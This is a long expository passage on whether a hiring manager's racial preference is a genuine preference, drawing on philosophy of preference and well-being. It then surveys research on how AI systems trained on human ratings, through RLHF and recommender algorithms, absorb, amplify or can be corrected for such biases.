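It is easy to confuse the claim that this manager wants race to count with the claim that others therefore have a reason to let it count. A doctor may know that a patient wants more opioids and still refuse to prescribe them. But people who find a preference repugnant are often tempted to deny that the person really has it, and some theories of preference seem to support that denial.

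### What the manager would want with full information

On these theories, people's real wants are the ones they would have if they knew more and thought more clearly. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished two kinds of preference in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. A person's manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, including any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the best state of mind for choosing.

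In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, the person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind, while nobody praises, blames or pressures them.

Peter Railton added a refinement in 1986, which the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes. He asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual, less informed person to want. This can differ from what the informed version would want for themselves. A manager who knew exactly how race affected each rating could read the names and correct for it, so they wouldn't need anonymous files. But they might still want their less informed self to use them.

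Suppose 0.3 of the manager's half point comes from a false belief that black applicants leave sooner, and 0.2 comes from a liking for white colleagues. Full information would remove the 0.3, so a black applicant whose qualifications earn 7.4 would get 7.2 instead of 6.9. It is much less clear whether it would also remove the other 0.2. Brandt thought that people lose some desires once they see that they picked them up from others or from a few untypical experiences, and many racial preferences probably began that way.

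But nothing guarantees it, because an aversion learned early enough might survive any number of facts. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical book chapter on Brandt, points out that any desire that survives, for whatever reason, then counts as rational on his view. The manager could prefer the company of white people without being mistaken about black people. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), R. M. Hare discussed the extreme case of a Nazi so committed that he would want to die himself if he turned out to be Jewish. Hare thought such fanatics were rare, but could not show that they were confused.

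Nobody can carry out the procedure either, so an observer has to guess what the informed manager would want. Observers who are sure that racism is irrational will tend to guess that the manager's racism would disappear. That guess may be right about many people, but it is a prediction about psychology, and the observer's moral confidence is poor evidence for it.

### Purifying preferences

Economists face a similar problem whenever people's choices depend on details that seem not to matter. Many treat some of these choices as mistakes and work out what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler rely on it in *Nudge* (2008) when they recommend steering people towards the decisions they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

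Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent whose choices are distorted by faulty psychology. Economists then use psychology to explain people's mistakes but take the inner agent's rationality for granted. There may be no such agent, and so no inner preferences to recover.

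Their main example is Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which one the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations, and who knows everything about the health effects of the fruit and the pleasure of the cake. If those facts don't determine which is better overall, SuperReasoner may still feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. Purifying Joe's preferences would then leave no fixed preference between cake and fruit.

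The manager could be in the same position. Suppose the deduction is 0.5 points when the manager rates files one at a time and 0.1 points when the manager compares two matched files side by side, and the manager stands by both. Careful reasoning might show that the two deductions are inconsistent, but it wouldn't show whether the right one is 0.5, 0.1 or 0. Infante and colleagues allow that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. The false belief about who leaves is also an uncontroversial mistake, but the liking for white colleagues isn't, because there is no equivalent of the lower price to check it against.

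In a later reply to Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently, by separating how well a person reasons from how well their preferences fit together. An economist can look for conflicting preferences without assuming there is a flawless reasoner inside anyone.

This may rescue purification, but it doesn't help anyone who hopes purification will remove racism. A manager who deducts the same half point for race every time has consistent preferences. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. If the manager's preference is consistent and doesn't change when the manager learns the facts, the most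 accurate description is that the manager wants race to count.

### Leaving some preferences out of the count

Whether to act on that preference is a problem above all for utilitarians, who judge policies by how well they satisfy everyone's preferences taken together. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) reviews the debate, starting with an example from Bernard Williams in which most people in a society are so prejudiced that they dislike even knowing that a small minority lives among them. If enough people dislike it enough, adding up preferences will favour removing the minority.

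Hare replied that no real Nazis had desires strong enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang answers that the desires need not be strong if enough people have them. Suppose removal reduces each victim's welfare by 10,000 units and increases each prejudiced person's by 1. Removal then increases total welfare if prejudiced people outnumber victims by more than 10,000 to 1. Counting prejudiced preferences at a hundredth of their strength only raises the required ratio to a million to 1. One has to give them no weight to rule out the result altogether.

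Harsanyi would ignore preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are among a person's true preferences. He argued that people have moral obligations to one another because of a general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". Harsanyi accepted that some informed people would have such preferences, and gave a moral reason for ignoring them.

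But the manager may feel no malice and just be more at ease with white people. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin argued for a rule that covers more cases: utilitarians should count only people's personal preferences, about what they get themselves, and not their external preferences, about what others get. A white applicant to a segregated law school might favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. If external preferences counted, Dworkin argued, people's chances of getting what they want would depend partly on how much others respect or like them.

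Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out is undercounting, because it ignores part of what some people want. Chang agrees that Dworkin assumes what he needs to prove when he calls it double counting, but accepts excluding these preferences because a wish that some people matter less conflicts with the equal concern that makes utilitarianism attractive.

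It is hard to decide which preferences to exclude. Dworkin would also exclude personal preferences that depend on external ones. Chang objects that a government following this rule would have to ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and discourage them from doing so much of it. Chang would count moral views when they shape what people want for their own lives, so a wish not to encounter pornography can be a reason to restrict its public display. The manager could make a similar argument about not wanting to encounter black colleagues. One can answer that a job matters much more to the applicant than a street display does to the shop. But that answer weighs the interests of the people affected and no longer depends on what kind of preference the manager has.

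The blog post *Combining individual preference utility functions* faces the same difficulty. Dropping every preference about other people would also drop the wish that others have basic human rights. Dropping only hostile preferences requires a way to distinguish wanting higher status for oneself from wanting lower status for others.

### When exclusion passes for inference

Someone who excludes a preference brings in a value of their own. That may be entirely justified, but it is different from finding out what a person wants, and people can confuse the two. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), tries to avoid bringing in outside values by looking to the person's own wishes, or to the practice of counting wishes at all, for reasons to ignore a preference. He calls this laundering preferences and offers five grounds for it.

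| Goodin's ground for ignoring a preference | Does it apply to the manager who endorses the half point? |
|---|---|
| The person's choices misrepresent what they prefer | No, the manager confirms the preference |
| People would give up such preferences if others gave up theirs | Only if the manager fears other people's preferences |
| The person would rather not have the preference | No |
| It conflicts with something that the person's other preferences imply | Perhaps, but someone has to find the conflict |
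| It conflicts with the reason for counting preferences at all | Yes, if the reason is goodwill towards everyone |

The second ground is weakest in the case that matters most, where a majority never needs the forbearance of some minorities and so has nothing to gain from the bargain. Goodin admits that this may happen. For the fourth ground, he suggests that a sadist enjoys humiliating people only because society recognises their dignity, and so implicitly wants public policy to respect it. Even if that is true of sadists, a manager who just likes an all-white office can enjoy it whether or not society recognises anyone's dignity.

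The remaining ground concerns the purpose of the count and would apply whatever the manager thought. Anyone who relies on it should say, "The manager wants this and we will not help." If they say instead that the manager doesn't want it, they are presenting their own values as the manager's. An observer who wrongly concludes that the manager wants race ignored will expect the manager to welcome anonymous files, and will be unprepared when the manager looks for ways around them.

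Goodin also distinguishes refusing to count a preference from forbidding the outcome it favours. Anti-discrimination rights mostly forbid outcomes, and he thinks this is not enough, because a state that weighs racist wishes has already insulted the people they target, even if those wishes are then outvoted. He suggests extending to citizens the rules of debate that stop legislators from insulting each other, but admits that legislators could still pass racist laws if they gave other reasons.

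### Does calling something a bias already take a side?

So far, this report has tested whether the half point is a fault in how the manager decides by asking whether the manager would reject it. Some philosophers use "bias" in a way that doesn't depend on the manager's opinion. Thomas Kelly (2022) defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. The norm can be moral, such as treating people with respect, or it can concern evidence, such as believing what the evidence supports. On this account, to tell whether the half point is a bias, we have to know whether there is a genuine norm against it, and we can't learn that by studying only the manager's mind.

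In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) compares Kelly's account with one that leaves norms out of the definition. Johnson treats a bias as whatever leads a mind or machine from incomplete evidence to one conclusion when others fit the evidence equally well. For example, people see shaded circles on a flat page as bumps or hollows because their visual system treats light as coming from above. This bias is usually helpful. The definition also covers an evaluator who writes books arguing that women are worse at mathematics, and one who believes in equality but finds a female applicant somehow unsuitable. Johnson accepts that a further theory is needed to determine which biases are bad. Johnson therefore needs a norm to call the half point a bad bias, while Kelly needs one to call it a bias at all.

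Kelly also recognises a neutral use of the word, as in "a biased coin", which means only that the coin breaks an expected symmetry. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) defines bias in general this way, as a violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context. A rating that depends on race treats black and white applicants asymmetrically, but one that depends on experience does the same to novices and veterans, and hardly anyone objects to that. Applying the definition to hiring therefore requires deciding which symmetry is relevant, which is the original question of which features should count.

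The alternative is to let people's own standards decide, as Armstrong does in defining prejudice. This helps anyone trying to learn what a person values, because they don't have to be right about ethics first. It also fits what Harsanyi called preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for them. But that principle concerns only what is good for the manager, and the ratings mostly affect the applicants.

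The two approaches differ most on the manager who endorses the half-point deduction. Judged by the manager's own standards, this manager has no bias to correct, while one who makes the same deduction unwillingly does. If Kelly's account is right and fairness forbids counting race, both managers are biased. Kelly uses this kind of disagreement to explain why people think they are less biased than others. They check themselves against norms they already accept and find that they comply.

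A person's own standards are the better test for describing what they want, though a moral norm is better for criticising the ratings. Psychology alone can't supply either test, because even the first assumes that considered approval has more authority than habit or feeling. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of normative assumption cannot be derived from behaviour.

### Is the manager making a mistake?

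Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Most would say that the manager really wants race to count but is wrong that it should, much as someone can sincerely believe a false theory of medicine. On this view, excluding the preference does not necessarily impose one taste on another, because the people who exclude it may be right. They may also be wrong, and realism gives them no special way to check.

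Some realists could go further and deny that a fully informed racist is possible. *Ideal Decisions* (2005), another blog post, raises a question that goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. Is something good for me because my ideal self would choose it, or would my ideal self choose it because it is good for me? If the second is right, full information includes facts about what is worth wanting, and a manager who knew those facts might see that race has no importance. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes a similar reading of cognitive psychotherapy, on which a desire survives only because the person recognises that it is rational. But then racism disappears under the test because the test includes the assumption that racism is a mistake.

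Railton, a realist, takes the first route for a person's own good. Zhuang explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) that Railton thinks a person's good consists in natural facts about what their idealised self would want for them, so people can be wrong about it. His separate account of what is morally right gives equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. An all-white office could therefore be good for the manager and still be morally wrong.

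Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of people's attitudes. Sharon Street defends a version in which a person's reasons come from their own values. The standard test case is Derek Parfit's man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this obviously irrational. Street argues that if the man's attitudes really are coherent, he is very strange but not mistaken. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes a complication that Street recognises: if the man's preferences change at midnight, then on Tuesday he will regret having booked a painful operation for that day.

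On Street's view, a coherent racist would also be making no mistake. But unlike the man in Parfit's example, who suffers the pain himself, the racist hurts other people. Anti-realists can still appeal to their own values to condemn the manager, support laws against discrimination and refuse to help. They only give up the claim that the manager has overlooked a fact. So realists and anti-realists can agree about what the manager wants and what to do, but disagree about what justifies overruling the manager.

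### Wanting race to count for the sake of justice

Many people who want race to count want it to help groups that have suffered discrimination. Suppose a manager adds half a point for black applicants because local employers kept black people out of good jobs for generations. The manager accepts that the qualifications are accurate, so the half point isn't a correction for unfair reference letters. The manager adds it because they think justice requires more than an accurate assessment.

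Supporters of affirmative action argue that past discrimination still affects who has money, contacts and good schools, so ignoring race now would preserve advantages that people gained unfairly. Because people often hear about jobs through acquaintances, hiring some black employees can also help other black people find work. Opponents argue that each applicant has a right to be assessed as an individual. The white applicant who doesn't get the job may be poor and has done nothing wrong, while the black applicant who gets it may come from a wealthy family. Opponents also worry that the policy encourages people to think in racial terms and leads colleagues to doubt black employees who would have got the job anyway.

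Supporters of the extra half point say that every hiring rule disappoints people who have done nothing wrong, and that this one, unlike segregation, doesn't treat anyone as inferior. Opponents answer that losing a job because of one's race is unfair whatever the motive, and that help based on family income would reach disadvantaged people of every race. Supporters respond that such help wouldn't account for the discrimination that well-off black people also face. Better evidence could settle some of these questions, such as whether the policy helps the people it is meant for, but not whether fairness to individuals should give way to repairing an injustice to a group.

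Theories about excluding preferences don't settle this either. Harsanyi's rule doesn't exclude this manager's preference, because the manager bears nobody any malice. Dworkin's rule excludes "external" preferences, which are about what others get, so it excludes both the wish that black applicants get more jobs and opponents' wish that employers ignore race. Dworkin defended affirmative action, arguing that its contribution to a more equal society could justify it without counting anyone's external preferences. Opponents can likewise argue for race-blind hiring from a principle of equal treatment. Under Dworkin's rule, the number of people with external preferences for a policy carries no weight, and each side has to argue that its policy is just.

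On Kelly's account, whether the extra half point is a bias depends on whether it violates a genuine norm. Opponents think equal treatment regardless of race is such a norm. Supporters think either that this norm has exceptions or that applicants who have faced different obstacles are not alike in the relevant way. Calling the policy "biased" or "correcting a bias" therefore assumes an answer to the dispute. To learn what this manager values, one can ask what would make them stop adding the half point. A manager who wants to repair an injustice should be willing to drop it once the effects of the injustice are gone, while one who simply prefers black colleagues would want to keep it.

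Employers must obey the law whichever of these values they hold. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids refusing to hire someone because of race, even if the employer sincerely wants race to count. In *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), which Chang cites, the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not take a child from a divorced mother for marrying a man of another race. The court said that private biases might be beyond the law's reach, but the law could not "give them effect". The law on affirmative action varies more. The same court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, while Britain's Equality Act 2010 lets employers favour a candidate from an under-represented group over an equally qualified one in some circumstances.

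## Which features should an AI system treat as relevant when it learns from people?

Suppose an employer trains an AI system on ten thousand of the hiring manager's past ratings so that it can rate new applicants. Training adjusts the system until its predictions match the ratings as closely as possible. A system that matched them perfectly would mark black applicants down by half a point, as the manager did.

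Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe this as predicting one thing while hoping for another. A recommender system predicts clicks, and its designers hope that clicks reveal preferences. Companies that build chatbots rely on a similar hope when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices, and the chatbot then trains to get high scores. The usual formula is:

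probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward and β is how reliably people choose the answer with the higher reward. If β is 1 and A's reward is one unit higher, people choose A 73 percent of the time. The formula allows for random mistakes, but any consistent influence on people's choices ends up in r. If people usually pick the more flattering answer, flattery raises r whether or not they want it to.

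### Training on quick choices

How much bias a system picks up can depend on how people made the choices in its training data. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this with film recommendations. Participants browsed 42 films, each with the name of someone recommending it, and picked four. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a name carried no information about the film. Some participants had five minutes, a fast countdown and a warning that this was not much time. Others had 15 minutes and a message that this was plenty.

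In the first experiment, with 981 people, unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone from their own group, defined by race and gender (p < .10). Among rushed participants, the difference was 3.1 points (p < .01). The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same new participants. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations an average of 2.7 places higher than others, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

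Ranking can turn a slight preference into a large difference in position. Suppose 20 films are equally good, and people click on the ten their own group recommends 18 percent of the time and on the other ten 17 percent of the time. An algorithm that sorts films by predicted clicks will put all ten own-group films first, with an average position of 5.5, compared with 15.5 for the others.

In a second experiment, 753 white men showed no significant preference for their own group, and the estimate was slightly smaller for rushed participants (0.5 points) than for unhurried ones (0.8). Yet the algorithms trained on the rushed and unhurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 and 1.9 places higher, respectively. Agan and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can make a bias detectable when the choices are too noisy to show it. But the algorithms may have amplified a chance pattern in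 their training data, in which case their biased rankings would not be evidence that the participants were biased.

The team also examined two algorithms on Facebook. News Feed learns from how people react to posts as they scroll, while People You May Know learns from whom they add as friends, a decision users say they think about more. In the American study, 662 users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see posts near the top of their feeds. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. The researchers found no such difference in the friend suggestions of 436 users, and could rule out a gap larger than about 0.19 places. Among 200 users in India, News Feed ranked posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. The estimate for friend suggestions there was too imprecise to rule out a gap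 of 0.8 places.

Users rated posts by their own group and by others very similarly, which suggests that News Feed had learned a preference they didn't endorse. But the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and the researchers could not see how either worked. News Feed might, for example, favour close friends, who are more often of the same race. The result persisted when the team excluded family members, but closeness among friends could still explain it. Agan (2025), in *Automating Automaticity*, registered further online experiments on the same idea.

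### Building a known bias into the model

If designers know how people go wrong, they can include the error in their model of how people choose. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for temptation. They modelled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gradually after that. In a simple version:

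present value = amount / (1 + days of delay)

$100 today is then worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110.

Evans and colleagues describe a character, Alice, who sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Over three trips, a similar character ended up with doughnuts twice and at the café once. A model that ignored temptation inferred that the character preferred doughnuts, while their model, which included it, gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café. Most people would probably find their model's inference sensible. When the researchers asked 120 people to explain Alice's route, the participants rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation.

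The normative assumption is that Alice's preference when she is far from the shop reflects what she wants, and the temptation she feels near it doesn't. Another character, Beth, takes a longer route to avoid passing the shop, which is some evidence for this assumption. The manager might similarly give up time to have names hidden. Without evidence of that kind, a designer who built a deduction for race into the model of the manager would be assuming that the manager doesn't want to make that deduction.

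Later work found that a known bias can make preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole no matter which of two rewards is larger, so the person's movements reveal nothing about the rewards. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so the optimist's movements show which reward is larger.

Designers never know a bias exactly, so Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much an error in the model matters. They proved that a tiny error can make the inferred reward badly wrong, but only by constructing a person whose behaviour deviates at exactly the observed actions. Under a smoothness condition that many ordinary biases seem to satisfy, they proved a more encouraging result:

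expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the model's error halves the largest average error possible in the inferred reward. The model's error is the difference between what the person does and what the model predicts for someone with the person's true reward. But we can't measure that difference without knowing the true reward, so the theorem doesn't help us decide whether a manager wants the half point.

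### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid specifying biases. They trained a neural network to imitate a person's way of planning, and inferred the reward at the same time. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from using a network that planned less accurately than an exact algorithm. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

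Better networks could plan more accurately, but separating the planner from the reward would still require a normative assumption. One possible assumption is that people's biases stay the same from task to task while their goals change. This might identify overconfidence in a pilot who also plays chess, but it would not identify the manager's half-point deduction as a bias, because a committed racist would also mark black people down whether they were job applicants, tenants or borrowers.

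### Comparing what people do with what they approve of

Agan and colleagues suggest that a platform survey a small sample of users about what they want to see, and train a system to predict where clicks differ from the answers. The platform can then correct its rankings for everyone. The system would learn from the survey which kinds of posts people click on more than they want to, so the platform doesn't have to decide in advance which groups to protect.

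The normative assumption is that people's considered answers are better evidence of their preferences than their clicks. This seems right when the race of a post's author influences who clicks on it. It is less obviously right when someone rates an article on tax policy seven out of seven and then watches a video of a dog, since the rating may reflect the kind of reader they would like to be.

If a platform has no survey answers, Agan and colleagues propose comparing a more automatic action with a more deliberate one. Suppose users linger on posts by their own group 6 percentage points more often than on other posts, and comment on them 2 points more often. In a simplified version of the method, each gap is a real preference plus an automatic bias. If the bias is three times as strong for lingering as for commenting, it adds 6 points to one and 2 to the other, and the real preference is zero.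 If it is only twice as strong, it adds 8 and 4 points, and users really prefer the other group's posts by 2 points. The conclusion depends on this ratio, which the platform can't work out from clicks and would have to estimate from what users say about how much thought they give to each action.

### Asking which features matter

A system can also ask people why they chose as they did. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a person compares two mushrooms, says which features mattered, and also compares the mushrooms feature by feature. The system treats every unmentioned feature as irrelevant. It makes new training examples by swapping those features and keeping the person's choice the same. If the mushrooms differ in six features and the person mentions two, one answer yields 15 further comparisons.

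Applied to hiring, this would teach a system to ignore race, which leaving race out of the data would not do. The kidney study omitted race from its descriptions of patients, so a system could not learn anything about race from its data. In the hiring example, the manager says that experience and test scores decided the choice, and the system learns to make the same choice when the applicants' races are reversed. It would also learn to ignore the district if the manager had not mentioned it.

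The normative assumption is that people's lists are complete and that they want only the listed features to count. Peng and colleagues distinguish two versions of this assumption. In the first, an unmentioned feature is irrelevant in general. In the second, which they chose as more cautious, it is irrelevant only for the values it takes in this comparison. If the manager forgets to say that a forged certificate should count, and neither applicant forged anything, the second version creates no examples with forgeries and so doesn't teach the system to accept them.

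In simulations, the method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary RLHF to learn an accurate reward, especially when few features mattered. A study with 36 people gave similar results. Describing the important features did not take participants significantly longer, though 12 people per group is too few to rule out a moderate difference. Participants followed scoring rules the researchers gave them, so the features they left out really were irrelevant. The study therefore did not test what happens when someone sincerely leaves out a feature that swayed them.

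In that case, the system can learn the wrong weights. Suppose a white applicant has six years' experience and a test score of 70, and a black applicant has five years and 90. By the manager's own weights, their qualifications earn 7.1 and 7.2. The half-point bias lowers the black applicant's rating to 6.7, so the manager picks the white applicant and cites experience. The system then swaps the races and learns that one more year of experience outweighs 20 more points on the test, whatever the applicant's race. But the manager's own weights give 20 points 0.6 and a year only 0.5. If white applicants usually have more experience, the system will still favor them by giving experience too much weight. This is another reason for the manager to name the relevant features before choosing.

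### Giving less weight to suspect choices

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep people's choices but have a language model judge how likely it is that a bias affected each one. They replace the fixed β in the RLHF formula with:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

D is the judged probability of bias, θ is the threshold above which a choice loses most of its influence, and k controls how abruptly this happens. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.018 and one with D = 0.1 gets 0.982, so three choices that seem biased count for much less than one that seems sound.

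They tested this on multiple-choice questions about errors such as the gambler's fallacy, marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. On the larger of two datasets, a small language model answered 42.4 percent of questions correctly before this training, about 2 percent after training with a fixed β, and 67.6 percent after training with the adjusted β. The improvement depended on how accurately the judge detected each kind of bias. On all 21 kinds that the judge detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, the model's score rose by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. On the four where the judge was close to guessing, the score barely improved.

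These labels were simulated, and every question had a correct answer. A coin that has landed heads five times is no more likely to land tails next, whatever anyone prefers. The normative assumption here is that people never want to depart from the correct answer, which is reasonable for coins. Horter and colleagues left out the dataset's questions on stereotyping because those questions reflect "social bias rather than a cognitive bias", so the experiment provides little evidence about race. Their judge also evaluates one comparison at a time, but the half point appears only across many comparisons.

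Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They answer that they allow this only where long-running experiments have found people to be less rational. That answer would not cover a manager who understands the half point and stands by it. The table shows how each approach would treat three managers who give the same ratings.

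| Approach | Rejects the half point | Openly stands by it | Wants it but hides this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a racial bias into the model | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it |
| Learn the bias from ratings alone | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Compare ratings with approval | Removes it | Keeps it | Removes it |
| Ask which features matter | Removes its direct effect | Keeps it | Removes its direct effect |
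| Give suspect ratings less weight | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |

A system meant to find out what managers want should therefore compare their ratings with what they approve of, or ask them. But the law forbids the half-point deduction, so a system that rates real applicants should remove it for all three managers, including the one who openly wants it.

### Why deleting race may not remove its effect

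The obvious way to remove the half point is to delete race from the training data. Take the district where 70 percent of black applicants and 20 percent of white applicants live, and suppose that half of all applicants are black. This time the manager ignores addresses, but the data include them. About 78 percent of applicants from the district are black, compared with 27 percent of the others, so a system that can't use race will find that living in the district lowers ratings:

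deduction for the district = 0.5 × (0.78 − 0.27) ≈ 0.25

Black applicants then lose 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.18 points on average, and white applicants lose 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. About a quarter of the original gap remains, and white applicants who live in the district now lose points too. With more proxies, such as schools and hobbies, more of the gap would remain.

It would be better to keep race in the data during training and neutralise it afterwards. The system could then attribute the half point to race and give the district no weight. When rating new applicants, the employer would enter the same race for everyone, so the deduction would affect them all equally. This works only if the manager's bias takes a form that the system can separate from the other features, and it would also remove a correction for unfair reference letters.

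Language models can have a related problem even if nobody deletes anything. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3 with a version that had been through alignment training, which is meant to make a model helpful and harmless. The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts in two matched forms. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked the model to pair the words itself, in a task much like the Implicit Association Test.

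| Share of responses linking "black" with bad traits, guilt or weapons | Base model | After alignment training | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment training nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit pairings more lopsided. To find out why, Sun and colleagues took a smaller version of the model and copied its internal activity for "black" and "white" into a new prompt, which asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. Activity from the aligned model's implicit prompts made colour the more likely answer, while with the base model the two answers were about equally likely. They suggest that the aligned model has safeguards against racist answers, but that these don't operate when it fails to represent race.

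They tested this by making the smaller model represent race more strongly. Inserting activity from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced biased pairings from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Fine-tuning the model's early layers on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race reduced them to 42.3 percent, and also reduced explicit bias. The insertion is the cleaner test, because many of the fine-tuning examples also described racial inequality and so could have taught the model more than what the words meant.

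If the aligned model takes "black" to mean a colour, it is doubtful that pairing it with "guilty" is a racial bias. Sun and colleagues count any pairing that people could plausibly read as racial. But when they replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model made biased pairings only 38.5 percent of the time, less than chance. So the study shows that a model can behave well when race is obvious and differently when race is only one possible reading, but not that alignment training made the model more hostile to black people. A developer who tried to delete the concept of race from a model would risk creating more ambiguous cases like these, because the model could no longer recognise when a correction was needed.

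### Features that training exaggerates

A system can also give a feature more weight than the people it learned from do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to questions to be longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or fuller of jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. They compared the preferences of reward models and of chatbots acting as judges with the majority view of three people. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time and the longer version 60.1 percent of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness.

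People liked lists too, so the reward models' preference for them was not much of an error. Their preference for jargon is a better example of exaggeration. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4 percent of the time. That slight advantage may have arisen because experts write good answers and also use jargon. The reward models seem to have treated such features as signs of quality in themselves. On the rewritten answers, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

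So even if everyone who compared answers wanted only substance to count, the reward model could still reward style. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training pairs in which the rewritten answer lost. Average disagreement with people fell modestly, from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Like the swapped mushrooms, the added pairs show the system which feature should not matter, so someone has to think of that feature first.

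### When is identity a legitimate reason?

Personal AI agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, make many small choices for people who have never said which features should count. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, studied what language models then assume. They had GPT-5.4 play 20 characters from each of several racial, gender or political groups, and gave them all the same everyday choice. They collected 506 situations in which the groups chose differently. In one, 25 percent of very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character in the other political groups did. Two other models, tested on 306 of the situations, ranked the groups in broadly the same order.

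The researchers searched for such differences and rewrote situations that didn't produce one, so the total doesn't measure how common they are. The characters also weren't real users. Still, in almost half the situations, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice.

Five hundred Americans then saw pairs of these situations and chose which one in each pair more urgently needed a review for bias. When different people judged the same pair, they made the same choice 52.9 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Some participants also explained their choices, and Alexander and colleagues found two questions underlying many of the explanations: whether the group was a legitimate reason for choosing differently, and whether the difference matched what the participant expected.

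| | Difference matched expectations | Difference did not match, or participant had none |
|---|---|---|
| Group is not a legitimate reason | Stereotyping: 40 comments | Arbitrary: 27 comments |
| Group is a legitimate reason | Realistic: 28 comments | Distorted: 51 comments |

By this count, participants treated identity as an illegitimate reason in 67 comments and accepted that it could be a legitimate one in 79. In one situation, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it was just what a woman would do. Participants were more likely to mention stereotyping or racism when the groups differed by race (21 percent of comments) than by politics (5 percent) or gender (7 percent).

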